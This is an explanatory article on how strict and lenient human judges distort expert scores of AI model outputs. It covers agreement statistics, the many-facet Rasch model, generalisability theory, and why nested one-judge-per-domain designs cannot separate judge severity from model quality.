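# How strict and lenient judges affect expert scores of AI behaviour

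## How expert scoring works and what a strict judge does to a score

In an expert-scored evaluation, members of a profession read and mark an AI model's work. Physicians mark answers to patients, lawyers mark memos and contract clauses, and teachers mark lesson plans. Evaluators use this method when no answer key exists. For example, it takes a lawyer to judge whether a letter to a client is good. Evaluators average the marks in each field to get the model's score for that field.

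A score depends partly on who gives it. Two lawyers can read the same memo, find the same faults and still give it a 4 and a 6 because one is stricter. Examination boards have long faced this problem, and most of the vocabulary and statistical methods for it come from scoring essays and spoken exams.

### From prompt to score

Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, called prompts, and the model's response to each one is an output. A person, called the judge, reads the output and scores it against a rubric, a written list of what deserves credit. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed data in which 15 judges scored news summaries from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent) on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Other rubrics use many small yes-or-no questions, and the score is the total of the points.

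*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes how professionals wrote and scored 80 tasks in four domains (subject areas with their own tasks and judges): chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. For each task, the same professional writes the prompt, sets out what a good answer should contain in some 15 to 60 criteria, and marks three models' responses yes or no on every criterion. Reviewers with experience in the domain check each stage. A task takes 10 to 20 hours, and 38 people produced all 80.

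Experts are recruited by profession, and selection can be demanding. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026), which covers fields including law, finance, education and healthcare, sat an examination in their subject and then did a trial annotation, which a senior colleague reviewed. People who can pass such a test are scarce, and their time is expensive. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers assess AI legal work on 30 tasks. This took about 242 hours, which the paper valued at $48,500. In *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, a single expert comparison took over an hour on average. Some projects still use very large panels. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria of the medical benchmark HealthBench. The survey calls the cost of this approach prohibitive.

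With a fixed budget, evaluators can pay for more tasks or more judges per task, and second opinions are easy to cut. Wang and colleagues asked two more professionals to re-mark 1,127 of their 7,347 pairs of response and criterion, about 15%. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), each role-played counselling session has one expert's rating. Where experts scored the same material, they gave the same score only 42 to 47% of the time. Dividing the judges by profession leaves even fewer in each group, since ten experts spread over five professions average two each.

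Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that big examination boards use very large pools of trained, often long-serving judges, so a few unusual judges make little difference to the results. AI developers tend to hire smaller pools for temporary projects, where a few harsh judges can shift the results. This risk is greatest when a domain has only one judge.

### Severity, and the errors people confuse with it

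Severity is a judge's tendency to give lower scores than other judges would give to the same outputs, and leniency is the tendency to give higher ones. We can't tell whether a judge is severe or lenient without comparing their scores with those of other judges.

The tables below use invented scores on a scale of 1 to 7. Judge A's scores represent the average of a large panel. Judge B is strict and scores exactly one point lower than Judge A.

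| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Judge B (severe) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |

Judges A and B see the same differences between the outputs and rank them in the same order. But if a score of 4 counts as acceptable, Judge A accepts four outputs and Judge B accepts three.

Random inconsistency looks quite different. Judge C is too high on some outputs and too low on others, with no pattern.

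| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Judge C (inconsistent) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 |

Judge C's scores are unreliable for any single output, but the errors cancel in the mean. They cancel exactly here because the table is contrived, though they would nearly cancel over several hundred outputs anyway. Averaging does not remove Judge B's severity. If Judge B scored six hundred outputs instead of six, the mean would still be a point too low, and the small margin of error could make it look accurate.

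Centrality is the habit of crowding scores into the middle of the scale.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Judge D (central) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Judge A's scores for the worst and best outputs differ by five points, and Judge D's differ by one. A central judge, who keeps scores near the middle of the scale, will look severe if they see only excellent outputs and lenient if they see only bad ones.

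A halo occurs when one impression of an output affects a judge's scores on every criterion for that output. Here Judge E liked the clear writing and scored the output higher on the other criteria because of it.

| Criterion | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Judge E (halo) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Four criteria have in effect become one. Yang and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of rubric scoring. It means a long rubric may not provide as many separate pieces of evidence as it has criteria.

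Drift is a change in a judge's standard over time. An evaluator can detect it by adding the same output, unmarked, to the ones the judge scores each week.

| Same output, scored in | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge F (drifting) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If Judge F scores one model in the first week and its rival in the last, the first model scores two points higher only because Judge F became stricter in between. Real judges differ in how consistently they score over time, as the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes notes in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009).

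### What agreement statistics measure

Studies rarely publish each judge's average score. They usually publish a measure of inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different judges agree on the scores or the order of the same outputs. These are different kinds of agreement, and much confusion comes from reporting one as the other.

Exact agreement is the share of outputs to which two judges gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to mark AI answers as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of one small model's answers on average. But only 13.6% of that model's answers were correct, and two people who each marked a random 13.6% of answers as correct would agree about 76% of the time.

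Cohen's kappa removes that chance component. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the same small model, kappa was 0.618, much less impressive than 89.1%. Weighted kappa, the version for ordered scales, gives partial credit for near misses. Linear weights penalize a two-point disagreement twice as much as a one-point disagreement, and quadratic weights penalize it four times as much.

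The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts scored AI responses, and their scores had an ICC of 0.269. So about 27% of the variation came from differences between the responses, and the rest came from measurement error and disagreement between the experts.

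An ICC can describe a single judge or the average of a panel, and the two values can differ widely. For expert scores of simulated AI counselling, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports 0.20 to 0.26 for one judge on four of its scales and 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel average. The panel figures are rough because different experts scored different clients. Anyone planning to use one judge per domain needs the single-judge figures.

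Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, even when some of them didn't score every item.

Now take Judges A and B again, with their constant one-point gap over six outputs. Each row below describes the same twelve scores.

| Statistic | Judges A and B |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 1.00 |
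| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.53 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.85 |
| ICC, ignoring constant gaps between judges | 1.00 |
| ICC, counting constant gaps as error | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.86 |

The correlation is perfect even though the judges never give the same score, because correlation depends only on whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Subtracting one point, or three, from every score one judge gives doesn't change the correlation. A paper could truthfully report perfect consistency, using the correlation or the first kind of ICC, while one judge's average was a full point below the other's.

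Even the statistics that take the gap between judges into account may fall only slightly because of it, and how far they fall depends on how much the outputs vary. The ICC of 0.88 comes from a variance of 3.5 between outputs and 0.5 between judges: 3.5 / (3.5 + 0.5). Suppose the outputs had been more alike, so that Judge A gave 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and Judge B gave 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4. The gap is still one point, but the variance between outputs drops to 0.3 and the ICC to 0.38. When outputs are very similar, the ICC can be low even if the judges mostly agree. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two AI judges agreed exactly most of the time on some criteria but still had a low ICC, because nearly every message earned the same score.

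The same problems occur in real data. The two sets of scores behind *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, have a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87. In the Council of Europe supplement, Eckes describes two trained judges who both scored 21 essays on a four-level scale. Their scores had a correlation of 0.66, which does not show that the judges differed in severity. They agreed on only five essays, and the same judge was more generous on the other 16.

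One coder can be consistently stricter than another even when their reliability is high. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 AI models respond to a user who slides into psychosis. Two coders independently checked a sample of the replies for advice to limit or stop using the chatbot. They agreed on 95.3% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.90, which most readers would call excellent. On a broader category, any recommendation of professional help, they agreed on 83.7%. In every disagreement in both categories, the second coder was stricter.

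No single coefficient can detect a difference in severity between judges. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, conclude that neither consensus nor consistency indices can detect one. That is slightly too strong, since an exact agreement of zero alongside a correlation of 1 strongly suggests such a difference. The simplest check is to report each judge's average on the outputs they share.

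### Who scores what

That check needs outputs that more than one judge has scored, and the scoring plan determines whether there are any. For example, a plan might cover six outputs, three in medicine and three in law, with a physician and a lawyer as judges.

| Design | Medicine 1 | Medicine 2 | Medicine 3 | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | both | both | both | both | both | both |
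| Nested | physician | physician | physician | lawyer | lawyer | lawyer |
| Connected | physician | physician | both | lawyer | lawyer | lawyer |

In a crossed design, all the judges score the same outputs, so any gap between their averages comes from the judges. Eckes calls this the best design for measurement but says it is rarely practical. It has another drawback when the judges come from different professions, because a lawyer may not be qualified to score a drug dose.

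A connected design requires less scoring, since it only needs shared outputs to link every pair of judges, either directly or through other judges. Medicine 3 in the table is an anchor output, which lets an evaluator compare two judges who have no other outputs in common. One anchor output is enough to link them, but far too few to measure severity well. The benchmark that Philipp and colleagues built is connected because all ten physicians marked a core of 200 questions. The team divided the other 3,600 among them, with two physicians marking each question and the tenth stepping in where those two disagreed.

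Which judges score the same work can matter more than how many scores there are. In the language examination that Eckes analysed, one of the 18 judges scored two extra essays from each colleague's pile. Without that judge, the panel would have split into three groups with no essays in common. The many-facet Rasch model, which estimates severity and quality together statistically, relies on such shared work to put all the judges on one scale.

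A nested design has no such links, because each judge scores only the outputs of one group or domain. It is the natural way to organise an evaluation by profession, and the cheapest, since no expert is paid to score work that another has already scored. Suppose a model scores 5.5 in medicine and 4.5 in law, with one judge in each field. The lawyer may be like Judge B, one point stricter than most lawyers would be, or may be typical, and the model's legal work may be worse. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and a thousand more from the same two judges would not show which is right.

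## Statistical theory: separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, divides each score into a part that comes from the output and a part that comes from the judge. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the output, the criterion or the judge. An older method, generalisability theory, measures how much judges as a group add to the variation in scores, but doesn't estimate any particular judge's severity.

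### Building the model

The model began with tests that have right and wrong answers. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that the chance of a right answer depends on only two things, the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

P is the chance of a right answer, P / (1 − P) is the odds, and the logarithm is the natural one. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. If they are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. If ability is one logit higher than difficulty, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, or a chance of 73%. If it is two logits higher, the chance is 88%.

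Judges usually have more than two scores to choose from. The version for ordered scores, which David Andrich published in 1978, models the odds between each pair of adjacent scores. For example, it gives the odds that a score is a 3, given that it is either a 2 or a 3. Each step has its own threshold, because the move from 3 to 4 may be harder than the move from 2 to 3.

Linacre then added the judge. In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a manual page for the Facets software, Linacre describes severity as one more quantity to subtract. For scores of AI outputs, the equation is:

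log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_k | The chance that the judge gives score k |
| P_(k−1) | The chance that the judge gives the score just below k |
| Quality | How good the output is, in logits |
| Criterion difficulty | How hard it is to score well on this criterion |
| Severity | How strict the judge is; negative for a lenient judge |
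| Threshold_k | How hard the step from k − 1 to k is, for all judges alike |

A judge who is one logit stricter has exactly the same effect on a score as an output that is one logit worse.

When judges score harm, the meaning of "severe" depends on the direction of the scale. Niu and colleagues fitted the model to ratings of chatbot conversations in which a higher score meant more harm. Their most "severe" judge, at 1.66 logits, found the least harm, so most people would call that judge lenient towards the chatbot.

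### One output, three judges

Suppose a judge of average severity, 0, scores an output of quality 0.5 from 1 to 4 on a criterion of difficulty 0, with thresholds of −1.4, 0 and 1.3. The equation gives the log-odds of each step from one score to the next. Adding the log-odds of all the steps up to a given score, then raising e to that total, gives the score's relative weight. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 23.66, gives the probability of each score.

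| Score | Log-odds of the step | Running total | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1.00 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 − (−1.4) = 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.69 | 28.3% |
| 3 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 2.4 | 11.02 | 46.6% |
| 4 | 0.5 − 1.3 = −0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 20.9% |

The expected score is the average of the four scores, each counted by its weight:

(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 6.69 + 3 × 11.02 + 4 × 4.95) / 23.66 = 2.84

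For a strict judge of severity 0.66, every step loses 0.66, so the log-odds become 1.24, −0.16 and −1.46. For a lenient judge of severity −0.66 they become 2.56, 1.16 and −0.14. The same arithmetic then gives:

| Severity | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | 3 or 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.66 (lenient) | 1.1% | 14.2% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 84.7% | 3.23 |
| 0 (average) | 4.2% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 20.9% | 67.5% | 2.84 |
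| 0.66 (strict) | 12.4% | 42.7% | 36.4% | 8.5% | 44.9% | 2.41 |

If a 3 counts as acceptable, the output passes about 85% of the time with the lenient judge and 45% of the time with the strict one.

The gap between these two judges is 0.82 points for this output, but it shrinks for an excellent one because neither judge's score can go above 4. For an output of quality 4, the lenient judge's expected score is 3.97 and the strict judge's is 3.88. The main reason for working in logits is that subtracting a fixed number of points from a lenient judge's scores would correct some outputs too much and others too little.

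### Estimating severity from shared outputs

It may seem impossible to measure a judge's severity without first knowing how good the outputs are. With shared outputs, the unknown quality cancels out. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 outputs as acceptable or not. They disagree on 40 of them: Judge A accepts 30 that Judge B rejects, and Judge B accepts 10 that Judge A rejects. For any one output, the odds that a judge accepts it are e raised to (quality − difficulty − severity). Dividing A's odds by B's removes quality and difficulty, which are the same for both, and leaves only the difference in severity:

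30 / 10 = e^(severity of B − severity of A)

The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so Judge B is about 1.1 logits stricter. This estimate would be the same, apart from chance, if the outputs had been better or worse.

With many judges and a longer scale, software does this by starting from rough guesses and calculating the total score expected from each judge if those guesses were right. If a judge's actual total is lower, the software raises that judge's severity. It adjusts the values for outputs and criteria in the same way, and repeats the process until the expected totals match the actual ones. Winsteps notes that the calculation uses only the scores that exist, so judges don't have to score everything, provided the design is connected.

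The scale has no natural zero. Uto and Ueno point out in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* that adding a constant to every difficulty and subtracting it from every severity leaves the probability of every score unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix the zero themselves, usually by making the severities average 0. A severity of 0 then means "as strict as this panel on average", so the model can't show whether the whole panel is harsh.

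This matters when analysts fit the model to two panels separately, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does with human and AI judges of summaries. Each fit has its own zero, so a human judge and an AI judge who both have a severity of 0.5 may not be equally strict. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) instead put AI judges of hate speech on the human judges' scale. They fixed the comments' scores and the criteria's difficulties at values from human judges and estimated only the AI judges' severities and the thresholds.

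### Adjusted scores

To adjust a score, the analyst uses the output's estimated quality to calculate the score expected from a judge of average severity. If the strict judge in the example averaged 2.41 over many scores for outputs of the same quality, the estimated quality would be 0.5 and the adjusted score 2.84.

In the Council of Europe supplement, Eckes adjusted the scores from the examination with 18 judges, a test of written German. Two judges scored each essay on three criteria, and the average decided the candidate's level, from 2 to 5. The judges' severities ranged over 4.64 logits, despite extensive training. One candidate got the two strictest judges and averaged 4.33, which meant level 4, but the adjusted score was 4.84, which meant level 5. Another candidate got two lenient judges and would have dropped from level 5 to level 4 after adjustment. A third got one strict and one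 lenient judge, who placed the candidate two levels apart. Their errors nearly cancelled, so the average was 3.83 and the adjusted score 3.88.

Raw and adjusted scores correlated at 0.96 across all 307 candidates, but adjustment changed the level of 53 of them, about one in six, moving 41 down and 12 up. The correlation was still high because most of these changes came from small shifts in score across a boundary between levels.

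Adjustment corrects for severity, but it doesn't remove random error. One candidate in Eckes's table moved up to level 5 with an estimated proficiency of 4.12 logits, where the boundary was 3.76. The estimate had a standard error of 0.83, more than twice the 0.36 margin. The adjusted score is a better estimate than the raw average, but six marks are too few to show that this candidate belonged above the boundary.

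### Checking the judges

The standard error of a judge's severity indicates how precise the estimate is, and it shrinks as the judge scores more work. In the German examination, a judge with 204 scores had a standard error of 0.15 logits, and one with 60 scores had 0.30. To compare two judges, analysts divide the difference in severity by the combined standard error. Two judges with severities of 1.83 and 1.21 and standard errors of 0.18 and 0.22 differ by 0.62 / √(0.18² + 0.22²) = 2.18 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

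**Infit.** This statistic measures how predictable a judge's scores are, given their severity. For the output in the worked example, the model expects the average judge to give 2.84, with a standard deviation of 0.80. A score of 3 is unremarkable, but a score of 1 is 2.3 standard deviations too low. Infit adds up the squared gaps between real and expected scores and divides them by the total that the model predicts:

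infit = sum of (score − expected score)² / sum of expected variances

A value of 1 means the judge's scores vary as much as the model predicts, and 1.3 means 30% more variation. Linacre suggests accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, and others prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. A related statistic, outfit, gives more weight to isolated unexpected scores. High values suggest an erratic judge. Low values mean the scores are too predictable, which can happen when a judge keeps to the middle of the scale, lets an overall impression shape every score (the halo effect) or copies a colleague.

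Infit measures how consistently a judge scores, not how severely. The strictest judge in the German examination had an infit of 0.93, close to ideal. The five judges whom Niu and colleagues studied differed in severity by as much as 2.49 logits, but all had infit values between 0.89 and 1.16. They applied different standards, each quite consistently, so a project that screened its judges only for consistency would have kept them all.

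**Separation reliability** is the share of the variation in estimated severities that comes from real differences between judges rather than measurement error. The name can be misleading, because a high value suggests that the judges are not interchangeable. It was 0.98 in the German examination and 0.99 for the chatbot ratings.

Reliability can be near 1 even when judges differ only trivially in severity, because measurement error becomes tiny with enough scores per judge. Analysts sometimes convert the statistic into a number of distinct levels of severity, which can also mislead. Niu and colleagues, for example, report at least ten levels among only five judges. That number can only describe how finely the data could divide judges, so the spread of severity in logits is more informative.

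### What the model assumes

The model gives each output a single quality value, so the criteria must all reflect roughly the same thing. Niu and colleagues found that their six safety criteria did not. Questions about misinformation, bias and political affiliation seemed to measure separate things, and they warn that a combined score may hide real distinctions. Severity also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a lawyer is strict about citations and lenient about clarity. The model gives the lawyer an average severity near 0, which is wrong for both criteria. If the next batch of outputs has more citation errors, the lawyer will look stricter without having changed.

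Trained judges differ in which criteria they emphasize. Eckes describes some language examiners who concentrated on vocabulary and syntax and others who gave more weight to correctness or fluency. Analysts look for extra dimensions in the residuals, the gaps between actual and expected scores. If the residuals on two criteria rise and fall together, the criteria probably share something besides overall quality.

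The model assumes each judge's severity stays constant throughout the project, so it misses drift. If a judge moved from −0.66 to 0.66 halfway through, the estimate would be close to 0 and the model would barely adjust the judge's scores, even though identical outputs would average 3.23 early on and 2.41 later. The fit statistics might not reveal the drift, because if all the outputs were like the one in the example, the judge's infit would be only about 1.2, within even the stricter limits. Repeating outputs during the project is a more reliable check.

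How sharply judges distinguish good from bad can also change. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, analysed data in which 100 people each rated ten smells. The raters became better at telling the smells apart as they went on, with the measure of sharpness rising from about 0.86 for the first smell to 1.10 by the eighth or ninth. The paper also tested whether each rating depended on the smell before it. The estimated effects were large for some raters but too uncertain to rule out zero.

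Scores should be independent once the model has accounted for quality, difficulty, severity and thresholds, meaning that one score should not help to predict another. A halo effect violates this assumption. For example, if two judges score three criteria, but each judge bases all three scores on one overall impression, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the model's estimate. The quality estimates may still be reasonable, but the model understates their uncertainty.

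A similar problem arises when many judges score the same work. In the standard model, each extra judge makes the estimate of ability more precise, seemingly without limit. But fifty lawyers reading one memo learn much more about that memo than about how well the AI model does legal work. Mignemi and colleagues address this by giving each combination of person and task its own effect, so that precision depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of judges.

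### Judges who differ in more than severity

The standard model also assumes that judges share the same thresholds and are equally consistent. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. One physician may avoid the top score, and another may give it freely but rarely use the middle of the scale.

Linacre's framework already allows each judge to have separate thresholds. Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* shows how to go further, with a separate severity for each criterion, separate thresholds for each judge, or both. Uto and Ueno add consistency. Leaving out differences between tasks in how well they reveal ability, their model is:

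log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = consistency of judge × (quality − difficulty − severity − the judge's threshold_k)

The standard model sets consistency to 1. Lowering it to 0.5 halves all the log-odds and makes the scores more random. For the output in the worked example, an average judge with a consistency of 0.5 would give the lowest score 11% of the time, compared with 4% in the standard model.

To test how ignoring these differences affects accuracy, Uto and Ueno simulated ten judges scoring 30 people on five tasks, then altered some of the scores. In one test, they replaced half the scores of six judges with random ones. The typical error in estimated ability was 0.26 standard deviations with a model that allowed separate thresholds but assumed equal consistency, and 0.18 with the full model. When only two judges were affected, by overusing two scores, the simpler model did slightly better, with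 an error of 0.125 against 0.129. Each extra quantity has to be estimated from the same limited data, so adding one improves a model only if the gain in realism outweighs the extra estimation error.

They also tested the model on real scores from 34 university students, who each wrote four essays and scored one another's work. Ten more students scored the essays under specific instructions, such as to be strict or lenient. The estimates reflected these two instructions well. The two students told to be strict had severities of 0.77 and 0.81, and the one told to be lenient had −0.67, the lowest of anyone. Three students told to read each essay in under 15 seconds were not found to be inconsistent, which shows that a good consistency score doesn't prove careful reading.

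The researchers then estimated each writer's ability from different random sets of peer scores and checked how well the results agreed. With five scores per writer, the correlation was 0.60 for plain averages, 0.62 for the model without a consistency term and 0.65 for the full model. Doubling the number of scores to ten raised the correlation for plain averages to 0.72, a far larger gain than switching to the full model gave.

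Thresholds matter most when a score determines an outcome, such as pass or fail. A judge might have average severity over most of the scale but be unusually strict at the pass mark. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper using simulations and essay scores, found that this local strictness changed who passed. Ignoring it also biased estimates of overall severity and the thresholds.

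### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory starts from the variation in a set of scores and asks where it comes from. Classical test theory puts all error together, whereas generalisability theory gives judges, tasks and occasions their own shares. Researchers used it to compare human and AI scorers of a Chinese language examination in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). In a crossed design, each score has four parts:

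score = overall mean + output effect + judge effect + remainder

Suppose the variance in scores is 0.50 for outputs, 0.08 for judges and 0.42 for the remainder. The evaluator wants to measure the variance for outputs. The variance for judges comes from differences in severity. The remainder includes random inconsistency and disagreements about particular outputs, such as when one judge likes an output that the others dislike.

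Whether severity counts as error depends on how people will use the scores. If the question is which of two outputs is better and the same judges scored both, severity affects both equally and drops out. Only the remainder matters, and this is relative error. If the question is whether an output reaches a fixed standard, or if different judges scored the two outputs, severity matters too. Absolute error therefore includes both the judge variance and the remainder. Averaging over several judges divides both parts by the number of judges:

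absolute reliability = 0.50 / (0.50 + (0.08 + 0.42) / number of judges)

relative reliability = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.42 / number of judges)

With one judge, absolute reliability is 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50. With three it is 0.50 / 0.667 = 0.75.

| Judges per output | Absolute reliability | Relative reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

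Evaluators can therefore use the theory to estimate how much another judge would help before they hire one. Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges, and going from five judges to ten adds less than going from one to two.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams' creative proposals, shows that relative and absolute error can differ widely. Four judges each scored all 148 submissions, and their averages ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts such differences in severity as disagreement. But since every team was scored by the same judges, severity cancelled out of the comparisons between teams, and correcting for it changed nothing. The judges still agreed only moderately about which teams were better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.55. The scores could be used to compare teams, but their average would have been a poor measure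 of how good the proposals were in absolute terms.

Error variances can also be used to work out how large a difference between scores must be to be detectable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with AI judges, gives the smallest detectable difference between two AI systems as about 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance). Applied to single outputs with the variances above, the formula gives 1.8 points with one judge and 1.0 with three. The outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.7, so one judge's scores can't reliably separate two typical outputs, even when severity doesn't affect the comparison.

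If each judge scores each output only once, we cannot tell how much of the remaining variance is random and how much is stable disagreement about that output. *Ask Which, Not How Good* separated the two by running each AI judgement three times, which is much harder to arrange with people, who may remember their first answer. Estimates of judge variance are also imprecise when there are few judges. With three, the estimate rests on only two independent comparisons, so 0.08 could easily have been 0.02 or 0.20 with three different people. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats AI models and prompts as sources of error, reports reliability with a range of plausible values. This is sensible for small panels.

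The theory describes a group of judges but does not correct individual scores. Winsteps suggests this is why different institutions prefer different methods. Organisers of essay examinations want markers to behave like "scoring machines", and they see no need for individual corrections if the random error is small enough. Medical examiners act more like independent experts, and each pass or fail matters, so their boards have more reason to adjust scores. Professionals who score AI outputs are closer to the medical examiners in this respect, though evaluators usually want an average for each domain rather than a verdict on each output.

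### Should the data fit the model, or the model the data?

Most statisticians choose a model by how well it describes the data. If judges differ in consistency, they add a term for consistency. Followers of Rasch instead use the model to define proper measurement, and they treat scores that don't fit it as a sign that something went wrong. Sachdeva and Boudol take this view in their study of hate speech ratings, treating poor fit as information about the criteria, the judges or the concept itself, not as a reason to change the model.

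The main argument for the strict view is that severity loses its simple meaning when judges differ in consistency. Suppose two judges mark outputs as acceptable or not, with the same severity but consistencies of 2 and 0.5. The first judge accepts an output two logits above their common standard 98% of the time, and the second accepts it 73% of the time. For an output two logits below the standard, the figures are 2% and 27%. The second judge is stricter on good work and more lenient on bad work, so neither is stricter in general. The standard Rasch model always allows judges to be compared by severity, and the result doesn't depend on which outputs they happened to share.

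In practice, the strict view often means changing the scale. The hate speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol used included a question about genocide with five possible answers. People did not use these answers in an orderly way, and the fitted human scale reduced them to two. Niu and colleagues suggest a similar change for their chatbot ratings, where "unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm. These findings are useful, and agreement statistics can miss them. In the hate speech study, AI judges had an alpha of 0.76 on a question about violence even though they used its five answers in a disordered way.

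The case for flexible models is that judges differ, and assuming otherwise introduces errors. Mignemi and colleagues compared several models of the smell ratings using a score for predictive accuracy, where lower is better. The score fell from 11,166 for a model that already allowed differences in consistency to 9,646 for their full model. Nearly all of the improvement came from allowing particular combinations of rater, smell and question to have their own effects. Adding the order of the ratings lowered the score by only about 14 points.

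However, a flexible model can predict a judge's odd scores very well by learning that judge's habits, without necessarily measuring quality better. Nobody knows the true attractiveness of a smell, so the model's estimates can't be checked against it. Uto and Ueno's simulations are stronger evidence because the true abilities were known. They support the flexible model when many judges are erratic, but show little or no benefit when few are.

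The strict view also has a weakness when experts disagree for good reasons. If one physician consistently marks down answers that don't mention a rare but dangerous diagnosis, the model may flag that physician as a poor fit, and a hurried evaluator may remove the only judge who noticed the problem. Niu and colleagues make a similar point about safety ratings, where the evaluator may want to capture different views of harm. Neither kind of model can show whether an unusual judge is mistaken, so someone has to read the outputs that received the surprising scores.

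For a small panel of experts, it is usually better to start with the standard model, because there are too few scores to estimate several habits for each judge. An evaluator with more data can fit both kinds of model and compare the adjusted scores. If the ranking of AI models or the number of passes differs between the two, the result depends on an assumption about the judges, and readers should know that.

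## Statistical theory: what one judge per domain cannot reveal

The many-facet Rasch model can only compare judges who are linked by shared outputs. When each domain has its own judge, there are no such links. The table below gives invented average scores for two AI models on a scale of 1 to 5. One physician scored all the medical answers, one lawyer all the legal work and one teacher all the tutoring.

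| | Medicine | Law | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Model B | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 4.05 | 3.45 | 3.70 |

Both models score lowest in law, on average 0.6 points below medicine. The models may be worse at law, or they may be equally good at both and the lawyer may be 0.6 points stricter than the physician.

### Why the scores fit both explanations

Suppose severity takes the same number of points off every score a judge gives:

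expected score = quality − severity

MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, use this model for panels that assess research and grant proposals, except that they add a bias instead of subtracting a severity. Now raise the quality of every legal output by a constant c, and raise the lawyer's severity by c as well:

(quality + c) − (severity + c) = quality − severity

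Every expected score in law stays the same. The scores in medicine and tutoring don't involve the lawyer, so they stay the same too. Since c can be any number, the same scores fit an unlimited number of explanations:

| Lawyer's severity compared with the other judges | Model A's quality in law | Model B's quality in law | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 more lenient | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 and 3.4 |
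| Equal | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 and 3.4 |
| 0.3 stricter | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 and 3.4 |
| 0.6 stricter | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 and 3.4 |

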